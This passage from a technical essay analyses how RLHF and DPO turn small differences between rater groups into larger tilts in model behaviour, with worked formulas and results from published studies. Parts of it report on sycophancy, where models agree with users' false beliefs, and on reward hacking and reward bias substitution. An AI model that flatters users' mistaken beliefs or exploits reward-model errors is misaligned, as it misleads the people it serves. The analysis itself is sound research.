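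*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example of confounding in which medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. The data then can't show whether technical answers suit specialised questions in general or only the experts who tend to ask them. Someone without medical training who asks a specialised question may get an answer meant for a doctor.

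One experiment used a version of HH-RLHF with simulated labels, so that every pair had both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label. The reward models received the labeller's objective as an input. When each objective appeared in training only with its own type of prompt, all three models tested were less than 55% accurate on the opposite combinations (helpfulness on harmlessness prompts, and harmlessness on helpfulness prompts), where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data mixed objectives and prompt types more evenly.

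This is an extreme case, because the two objectives often conflict and the groups had no prompt types in common. Groups in PRISM overlap much more in what they ask about, so the errors should be smaller. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this confound.

One group's preference can also affect the reward model on prompts where the groups agree. Suppose group A picks the warmer answer on 70% of medical prompts and group B on 50%, while both pick it 50% of the time on everything else. Raising group A's share of the data from 50% to 80% should produce a tilt of 0.26 on medical prompts and none elsewhere. But if medical prompts make up 10% of the data and the reward model learns only a general preference for warmth, it will have a tilt of about 0.02 on every prompt. A model that partly distinguishes topics would fall between these extremes.

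Reward models do have trouble separating features that usually occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a simulated rater who gave an answer's truthfulness a weight of one quarter and its obedience to instructions a weight of three quarters. They varied how strongly these qualities were correlated in the training data and tested the models on new examples:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
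|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. A developer who tests a reward model only on held-out examples from the same dataset would hardly notice the problem. If one group's favourite style usually appears in accurate answers, the reward model may likewise give too much credit to the style and too little to accuracy.

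### Majority votes before training

If 53 of 100 people choose answer 1, a majority vote stores the same single label as it would if all 100 had chosen it. If this were the only pair, the reward model could always reduce its loss by widening the margin between the two scores. In practice, other pairs limit the margin, because the model has to give similar answers similar scores.

Voting also exaggerates small preferences across many similar pairs. If each rater has a 53% chance of choosing answer 1, independently of the others, the share of pairs on which it wins the vote grows with the number of raters:

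| Raters per pair | Votes won by answer 1 | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| 101 | About 73% | About 1.0 |

Five raters nearly double the tilt. Pooling alone could never raise the margin above group A's own 0.20, but voting can.

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), is an early study of how reward models treat disagreement. They obtained individual labels for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Raters' preferences clearly diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Most disagreements reflected personal taste, such as how long an answer should be, or different readings of an unclear prompt.

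The researchers trained reward models either on majority votes or on every individual label. They then measured the probability that each model assigned to the answer it preferred:

| Dataset | Training labels | Raters agreed | Preferences diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority vote | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref | All labels | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority vote | 0.751 | 0.722 |
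| HelpSteer2 | All labels | 0.718 | 0.678 |

Keeping all the labels made the models less decisive, as the formula predicts. But on MultiPref they were still about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. The formula gives the best margin for a pair whose split is known, but on a new pair the reward model has to predict from the text whether people would disagree. These models, built on Llama 3 8B, mostly couldn't. The MultiPref test had only 127 agreed and 178 contested pairs, so the small differences between the two columns mean little. The study also compared individuals' labels, not rater groups.

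### Training models to represent disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. These models were better at recognising contested pairs. On MultiPref they scored 0.615, compared with 0.438 for an ordinary reward model trained on all labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both kinds of model were about equally accurate at predicting which answer people preferred.

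Most datasets have too few labels per pair to measure disagreement directly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and used the split to estimate how much people would disagree. Their training loss uses a larger reward margin when the simulated judgements are unanimous. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Three annotators had estimated those preferences by guessing how many people out of ten would choose each answer.

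A more recent method models how strongly people hold their preferences. Ordinary DPO calculates a reward margin by multiplying the model's relative change in log-probability for the two answers by a fixed number, often 0.1. In Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), *MixDPO*, this multiplier follows a distribution whose shape the method learns from the data. The loss for one pair is

−ln( average of σ(multiplier × d) )

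where d is how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. The average is over possible values of the multiplier. Low values represent weak preferences and high values strong ones.

The results depend heavily on the dataset and on the distribution. Imai and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won:

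| Dataset and base model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

On PRISM, the gains were statistically significant only for the Pythia model. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version was significantly worse than DPO with both models. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method helps subgroups without affecting overall performance.

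Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO widened the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers across demographic groups in PRISM. But a model can widen this gap for everyone by moving further from its starting point, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that MixDPO represents minority groups better.

MixDPO can't represent groups that prefer opposite answers. Its multiplier is always positive, so if the model favours answer 1, every value of the multiplier implies a preference for answer 1 above 50%. MixDPO could describe two groups that prefer answer 1 63% and 57% of the time, but not 55% and 45%. *MiCRo* (2025) can represent opposite preferences because it gives each subpopulation its own reward function and lets the weights on those functions vary with the prompt.

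## How optimisation changes the size of a tilt

In the running example, an 80/20 mix of two groups gives warmer answers a reward margin of 0.12, whereas an even mix gives them none. Users see the effect of this margin only in how often the trained model gives the warmer answer, which also depends on the weight λ of the KL penalty and on what else the reward model rewards.

### Two answers that are otherwise equal

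For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The developer maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the same quantity in another form:

−λ Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)) )

Apart from a constant, the sum is now the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

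π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ). Z cancels when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(margin/λ). As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out, this is an ideal that common reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate, when they run nearly to convergence on a flexible enough model.

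The table applies the formula to a model that starts out giving each of two answers half the time. The last column shows, for comparison, an answer that 70% of raters prefer.

| λ | Odds multiplied by (margin 0.12) | Share after training (margin 0.12) | Share after training (margin 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 1.35 | 57% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 77% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 11.0 | 92% | Over 99.99% |

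At λ = 1, the model gives the warmer answer exactly as often as raters preferred it. Any smaller λ exaggerates their preference. At 0.1, a common setting for DPO, a 3-point lean among raters becomes a 27-point lean in the model. This is why *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

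The tilt's growth has no natural stopping point as λ falls. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that training with a KL penalty can in theory turn an uneven preference into a 100% to 0% split. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when λ is small enough, any advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the starting model. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards a larger tilt comes from maximising average reward itself. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, so developers have to tune it.

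### Answers that also differ in quality

Two answers usually differ in more than warmth. One may be more accurate or complete, and the reward model scores that too. Suppose quality adds a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to the reward of the starting model's answers. An answer one unit better than another then wins 73% of comparisons. Suppose also that half of the answers are warm and that warmth is independent of quality.

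Shapira and colleagues prove that if an answer outscores a share U of the starting model's answers, best-of-N sampling multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 64, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes 2.5 times as likely, while one at the 90th becomes one-twelfth as likely. The winning answer scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average. Among answers x standard deviations above the mean, the ratio of warm to cool is exp(0.12 × x) to 1, or about 1.33 to 1 at the average winning score. Best-of-64 therefore raises the share of warm answers from 50% to about 57%.

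If the answers had been equal in quality, best-of-64 would have picked a warm one almost every time, because even the smallest margin would have decided the choice. Differences in quality dilute the tilt because they decide most of the choices. The share of warm picks rises only from 53% with 4 drafts to 60% with 1,000.

For a comparison with KL-penalised training, both models should be at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The rule for best-of-N implies a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.17 nats for N = 64 (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). In KL-penalised training, multiplying by exp(quality/λ) moves the bell curve up by 1/λ, which gives a divergence of about 1/(2λ²). Setting this to 3.17 gives λ = 0.40. Multiplying the odds of a warm answer by exp(0.12/0.40) then raises the share of warm answers to 57.5%.

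The two methods also agree closely for other amounts of variation in quality:

| Standard deviation of quality | Warm answers, best-of-64 | Warm answers, KL penalty at the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.5% | 54% |
| 1 | 57% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 81% |

In the KL-penalised model, the dilution appears only because the distance is fixed. If the developer fixes λ at 0.1 instead, the odds of warmth still rise by a factor of 3.32 and the share is still 77%, however much quality varies. But if quality has a standard deviation of 1, the model would have to move 50 nats from its starting point and give answers averaging 10 standard deviations above the old mean. Best-of-N would need about 10²² drafts to reach the same distance. The starting model may be unable to produce answers that good, and a real training run would probably stop long before finding them.

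For small tilts, a simple rule connects the quantities:

increase in the trait's log-odds ≈ (tilt ÷ standard deviation of quality) × √(2 × distance in nats)

A small tilt therefore grows when the candidate answers are about equally good in other respects and the developer optimises hard. This may be true of the choice between a secular and a religious condolence, and of many choices of tone. The same tilt will hardly matter on a question where some answers are right and others wrong, unless it favours the wrong ones strongly enough to rival the reward for being right. A developer who reports only the margin of 0.12 should not be expected to convey its effect, which also depends on how much the answers vary in other respects and how hard the developer optimised.

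### What the starting model already does

So far half of the starting model's answers have been warm. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues covers any starting share p. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) over the starting model's answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average over those without it. The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With weak optimisation, the formula simplifies to

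change in share ≈ p(1 − p) × reward gap / λ

where the reward gap is the difference between the two kinds of answer in average reward. The direction of the change follows the gap. Its size also depends on p(1 − p), the variance of the trait in the starting model, which is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it always does the same thing.

A tilt of 0.12 in favour of warmth has very different effects on models with different habits:

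| Warm answers before training | After training, λ = 0.4 | After training, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 92% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 37% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 10% |

Shapira and colleagues write that a confident starting model effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds in the middle column, but in the last column a rare habit becomes ten times as common.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of a tilt, because exp(reward/λ) gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight than the rest. Suppose warm answers score 0.12 higher on average, but the scores of cool answers vary 10% more, with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. Optimisation increases the share of warm answers as long as λ is above about 0.88. Below that, the highest-scoring cool answers get enough weight to reverse the tilt, and at λ = 0.4 the share of warm answers falls to 41%.

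The theorem also connects the reward gap to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the gap equals their average log-odds of preferring an answer with the trait over one without it. This average can be negative even when answers with the trait win most comparisons, or positive when they lose most. For example, if raters preferred agreement 56% of the time in nine tenths of such pairs and 5% of the time in the rest, agreement would win 51% of comparisons, but its average log-odds would be −0.08.

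When the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the link weakens, which matters for small differences. Shapira and colleagues guarantee a positive gap only if the raters' average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices and all probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1, an average error of 1.1 percentage points voids the guarantee for a tilt of 0.12, although the tilt may well survive a larger error.

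Their experiments test the direction of the effect. They took factual questions and either added a false hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The reward gaps were measured on answers from a different model than the one being sampled, so they predicted the direction of the change on new text.

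The same mathematics applies to rater groups, with warmth in place of agreement. The 30 to 40% figure doesn't carry over, because it describes a bias in public reward models, not a difference between groups. Shapira and colleagues also compare a trained model with its own starting point, whereas the tilt from a group difference is a difference between two trained models. For example, if raters of all kinds dislike warmth in some context, one mix of raters might produce a reward gap of −0.50 and another a gap of −0.38. At λ = 0.4, training would reduce warm answers from 50% to 22% with the first mix and to 28% with the second, so the group difference would change the result by 6 percentage points.

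Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that raters who write their own prompts may reward agreement more, because they often share the belief they have just expressed. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts, so a belief that is more common in one group could affect both the questions and the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that training could likewise amplify a leaning that stressed raters share.

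### One ranking, two different models

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so any two reward models that rank answers alike choose the same answer. KL-penalised training also uses the distances between scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty's weight, λ, by c. If one reward model scores warm answers 0.12 higher and another doubles all of the first's scores, the two agree on every ranking and have the same accuracy. At λ = 0.1, a model trained with the first gives the warm answer 77% of the time, while a model trained with the second gives it 92% of the time.

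Rater groups can differ in this way. In the earlier example, two groups differed only in how often they answered at random, and their margins were 0.75 and 0.58. A reward model trained on either group would rank the answers the same way, but at λ = 0.4 the resulting language models would give the warmer answer 87% and 81% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to label errors and majority votes. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks a small tilt and a large quality margin by about a fifth each, while taking the majority of five raters nearly doubles both. With λ fixed at 0.1 and otherwise equal answers, the 0.12 tilt then produces warm answers 72% of the time with flipped labels and 91% with majority votes, instead of 77%. But if the developer adjusts λ to stay at a chosen distance from the starting model, these changes largely disappear, because only the ratio of the tilt to the quality differences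 matters.

A developer who discovers an unwanted tilt could subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction of this kind, a penalty of λ × ln(m₁/m₀) on answers with the trait. This penalty returns the trait to its starting share, but it requires a reliable detector for the trait, and they haven't tried it in training.

Lamparth and colleagues show how a correction can go wrong. They trained a small Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

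| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that removing the reward for one feature pushes the model towards others. They suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes the model sound more confident.

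These runs also show how far real training can be from the ideal. At the strongest penalty, an answer 10 tokens shorter gains 0.8 in reward. With the runs' λ of 0.02, the formula would multiply the shorter answer's odds by e⁴⁰ if the reward model otherwise scored both answers equally. The average answer became only 34 tokens shorter. Training stopped after 600 steps, and the algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales rewards within each batch of answers, so the λ isn't directly comparable with those in the tables above.

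For a small tilt, the side effects of a correction should be small as well. When features are normally distributed, the ideal formula gives

change in feature j = (1/λ) × Σ (change in the reward for feature k × covariance of j and k)

If warmth and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, removing a reward of 0.12 per unit of warmth at λ = 0.4 would shorten answers by 0.09 standard deviations. The side effect would be larger with a stronger correction, or on a feature more strongly correlated with warmth.

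Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful substitution, even if the test includes the true rewards. In their proof, they keep the reward model, correction and test set fixed and vary only the starting model. Four starting models lead to four outcomes: a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution and an overcorrection. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to establish a clean success. They recommend training or best-of-N runs from at least two starting models. Best-of-N alone would not detect a pure change of scale, so they also want developers to report the size of the scores before and after a correction.

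### Whether users are better off on average

A tilt changes whose preferences the model serves, and this raises the question of how well training serves users overall when they disagree. In Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), *Distortion of AI Alignment*, the measure of failure is distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained model

Each user gives every answer x a value u(x) between 0 and 1, and prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how decisively users choose. A distortion of 1 means users get all the value they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means they get half of it.

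Some loss is unavoidable because choices don't reveal how much people care. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Both produce a 50/50 result and a margin of zero. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person would tell them apart, which is one reason to record who made each choice.

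Gölz and colleagues work out how bad the loss can get in the worst case:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| RLHF | Between about k and a multiple of k² | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |

Nash learning skips the reward model and trains the language model so that no other model's answers are preferred to its own on average. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

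When users' preferences are weak, the losses are small. Without a KL limit, the exact upper bound on RLHF's distortion is [(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))]², where k limits how strong an individual user's preferences can be. At k = 1, a user with the strongest possible preference chooses the preferred response only 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.17, so users get at least 85% of the best achievable average. At k = 5 the bound is 6.4. A small difference between groups doesn't guarantee low distortion, because two groups may differ by only a few points while the individuals in both hold strong and conflicting preferences.

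The exponential loss comes from an example with three answers. Its logic is easier to see with specific numbers, here with k = 5:

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Answer c is 150 times as common in the comparison data as either of the others, so the rewards of a and b depend mainly on how often they beat c. Because a few raters strongly favour b, it beats c slightly more often than a does and gets the higher reward. The starting model almost never gives answer c, and the KL limit keeps it from learning to, so training can only shift it between a and b. With enough optimisation, the model settles on b, and users get less than a sixth of the benefit they would have got from a.

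The reward gap between a and b in this version is only about 0.03. Under the exp(reward/λ) formula, λ would have to be around 0.01 for b to reach 92%. A serious loss therefore requires both a misleading reward and very strong optimisation, as it does with a small tilt.

Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that the example depends on comparison data that look very different from the starting model's answers, and they leave open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, address that case in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within fixed limits, and find that worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to k × B in a representative range of KL penalties. B is a limit on how far the comparison data and the starting model differ, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio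 between the probabilities they give an answer. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, B is 2.3.

When the two match, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. Oko and colleagues conclude that the mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. In a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, they call the loss from a mismatch "relatively moderate" unless the mismatch is extreme.

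The two papers are compatible because the first covers RLHF without clipping under any mismatch, while the second covers RLHF with clipping under a limited mismatch. Bounding or reshaping rewards is also an established way to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), for example, tests a reward based on how strongly the reward model prefers an answer to a reference answer. Clipping can also remove a tilt directly, because a warm and a cool answer that both score above the upper limit get the same reward.

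Other models wrote the answers that raters compared in PRISM and Community Alignment, so a new model trained on those choices will give somewhat different answers. The reward model may then be least accurate about the new model's answers. Developers can avoid most of this problem by having raters compare answers from the model they are about to train.

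## What happens when models are trained on different groups' ratings

The most direct way to measure a tilt is to train the same model twice, once on each group's ratings, and compare how the two versions behave. Models trained on two random halves of a single group would also differ a little, so that difference serves as the baseline. Only a larger gap is evidence of a difference between the groups, rather than just between the particular people who took part.

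### Early evidence from fairness judgements

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers instead of chatbots on different groups' ratings. They showed 1,000 people pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that differed only in the social group they mentioned. Each person judged 20 pairs, mainly on whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and also guessed how the average American would answer.

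Differences in people's own views were modest. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 21% lower among people whose education ended at high school than among graduates, and 19% lower among independents than among Democrats. Each gap is about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations. Women and men hardly differed, with an odds ratio of 1.01.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each group's labels and tested it on labels from its own group and from others. To get enough data, they used people's guesses about the average American's views instead of what those people thought themselves. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which random guessing gives 50%.

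| Labels to predict | Classifier trained on the same group | Classifier trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Non-White annotators' | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| White annotators' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| Democrats' | 57.7% | 58.0% (Republicans) |
| Republicans' | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats) |

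If the groups had clearly different standards, each classifier should predict its own group best. That happened in only three of these eight comparisons, and the average advantage was 0.7 points. The classifier trained on White annotators' labels did better on both racial groups, and the one trained on younger people's labels did better on both age groups. This looks more like a difference in how much the classifiers could learn from each dataset than a difference in values.

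Lerner and colleagues found significant differences in accuracy between classifiers trained on labels from different genders, races and age groups. Their test compared 20 random splits of the same labels, so it can show that two datasets produce different classifiers, but not that labels from new annotators in the same groups would too.

When classifiers trained on different groups voted with equal weight, accuracy rose significantly for eight of nine groups, in most cases by about 4 points. Lerner and colleagues had hoped that equal weights would help groups with few annotators, but the largest groups gained too, and combining several classifiers usually reduces errors anyway. A comparison with classifiers trained on random subsets of annotators would have shown how much of the gain came from weighting the groups equally.

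### What an "18% less toxic" rating means

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, and each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

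All the prompts were about gender. An uncensored model wrote the 1,761 answers, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters disagreed about how to score a given quality in about 85% of answers.

According to the abstract, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservative raters rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberal raters did, and Black raters rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White raters did. The regression tables in the supplement show that these percentages are changes in odds, not differences in average ratings. Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" and estimated the odds of a higher rating, allowing for each participant's general tendency to rate high or low. The odds ratio for men's toxicity ratings is 0.821,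 an 18% reduction in odds. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would, rather than the 41% that an 18% drop in the rate itself would give.

The 27.9% is also wrongly given as the figure for emotional awareness. It is conservative raters' figure for sensitivity, and their figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%. Converted from odds in the usual way, the three headline gaps are 0.11, 0.13 and 0.20 standard deviations. They leave out the largest gap in the survey, 0.29, which is between people aged 51 to 60 and those aged 18 to 30. The older group found answers less helpful.

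The regressions estimate 70 demographic effects. Seven are significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance alone. After Holm's correction for all 70, three remain clearly significant: the age gap in helpfulness, Black raters' higher scores for sensitivity, and men's lower scores for stereotypical bias. Three other gaps were used for training. Of these, the gap between Black and White raters is borderline after the correction and the other two are not significant, though that doesn't show they are zero.

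### Trained gaps with the opposite sign

For each of the three contrasts, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of seven small open models, one on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1, and for toxicity, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.049 in emotional awareness therefore means that the share of answers judged emotionally aware differed by 4.9 percentage points.

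| First group minus second | Gap in ratings, log-odds | Gap in ratings, standard deviations | Gap between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women − men, toxicity | +0.20 | +0.11 | −0.035 |
| Liberal − conservative, emotional awareness | −0.24 | −0.13 | +0.049 |
| White − Black, emotional awareness | −0.36 | −0.20 | +0.046 |

The paper plots the gaps between groups' ratings beside the gaps between models trained on those ratings. Going by the regression tables, the two have opposite signs in all three contrasts. For example, conservatives saw more emotional awareness than liberals did in the same answers, but models trained on conservatives' ratings showed less of it than models trained on liberals' ratings. The ethnic gap in ratings was one and a half times as large as the political one, but the corresponding gaps between models were nearly equal.

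The opposite signs are compatible because the survey mostly measures differences in how high or low the groups score overall, which cancel when the same group scored both answers in a pair. The trained gaps must therefore come from something the regressions don't measure, such as differences in how the groups rank answers.

The way the ratings were collected makes such differences hard to learn. Each person rated five answers drawn at random from 1,761. Even if every prompt had five answers in the pool, only about 2% of raters would have seen two answers to the same prompt. Nearly all training pairs must therefore compare scores from two different people, so differences in how generously people rate add noise.

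The scores also depend on how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates emotional awareness. If its ratings match liberals' view of emotional awareness more closely than conservatives', a model trained on liberal ratings will score higher even if conservatives would prefer the other model. Ali and colleagues compared the judge with two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Random errors by the judge would make the gaps between trained models look smaller than they are, but errors that favor one group's taste could produce a 5-point gap on their own. Researchers could separate these possibilities by having members of both groups judge both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

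One group's ratings might simply be better training data than another's. Each group in a contrast supplied the same number of ratings, but the number of usable pairs may still differ, because two answers with equal scores don't form a pair. The samples were also small. The 138 Black participants can have supplied at most 690 ratings per quality, compared with 2,550 from the 510 men.

Two results are evidence against a general difference in data quality between the groups, since better data for one group would probably have improved its models more broadly. The models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and the models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. On a standard knowledge test, the average difference between the paired versions across all seven models was less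 than one percentage point in each contrast, but this is only weak evidence because the test has little to do with tone.

The p-values for the trained gaps (0.010, 0.001 and 0.002) imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.09 for the political gap, 0.02 to 0.07 for the ethnic gap, and −0.06 to −0.01 for the gender gap. These intervals reflect variation within and between the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people. If the liberal sample included a few unusually perceptive raters by chance, all seven liberal-trained models would benefit. The results therefore show that these particular sets of ratings produced different models. To extend the claim to liberals and conservatives in general, the researchers would need to shuffle the group labels among the raters and retrain several times. If group membership made no difference, the real gap would be larger than those from 19 random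 shuffles only one time in 20.

Stronger optimisation might enlarge the gaps. The supplement gives the DPO loss without a multiplier, which corresponds to λ = 1. At that setting, the ideal formula reproduces raters' preferences without exaggerating them. The models also answered at temperature zero, always choosing the most likely next word, so a tilt changes the answer only on prompts where two continuations were already about equally likely.

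### A larger effect from combining the ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five ways. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating per answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
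| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote reduced toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Converting the same people's ratings from a five-point scale to a two-point scale weakened the effect by 0.044, which was also larger than the gender gap.

Ali and colleagues take these results to suggest that majority votes suppress minority perspectives and that disagreement contains important information about safety. But averaging also merges minority views into a single score, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A simpler explanation is that the votes were close to random. Each answer had an average of 3.1 raters choosing among five scores, so often no score had a majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater, and majority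 voting gave similar results to picking one rater. Voting can exaggerate a small preference when people choose between two answers, but here it mainly discarded information.

Averaging and voting both leave one label per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the shortfall. The weak result for full agreement is probably due to a lack of data, since raters fully agreed on only about 260 of the 1,761 answers.

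### Changing the mix of raters

Developers are more likely to adjust the mix of raters than to train on one group alone. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did this with PRISM, aiming for a model that better reflects the values of the American public. They borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lot within demographic quotas. It has three steps:

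1. Set quotas from US population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each share to deviate by a tenth of its target.
2. Design a lottery over panels of 145 raters that meet the quotas. The algorithm makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
3. Draw one panel and train only on its members' choices, or keep all 1,394 raters and weight each one by their chance of being drawn.

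PRISM's raters could fill a panel of at most 145 people under these quotas. The quotas don't cover politics, and they apply to one trait at a time, so the panel may not have the right number of older Hispanic women, for example.

Sana and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each version of the data. For comparison, they also trained models on the unweighted ratings of all raters and on the ratings of the American sample that PRISM's makers had matched to the census. They tested the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times. Each model's score in the table is the average number of other models it beat.

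| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Passes through the data | Score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
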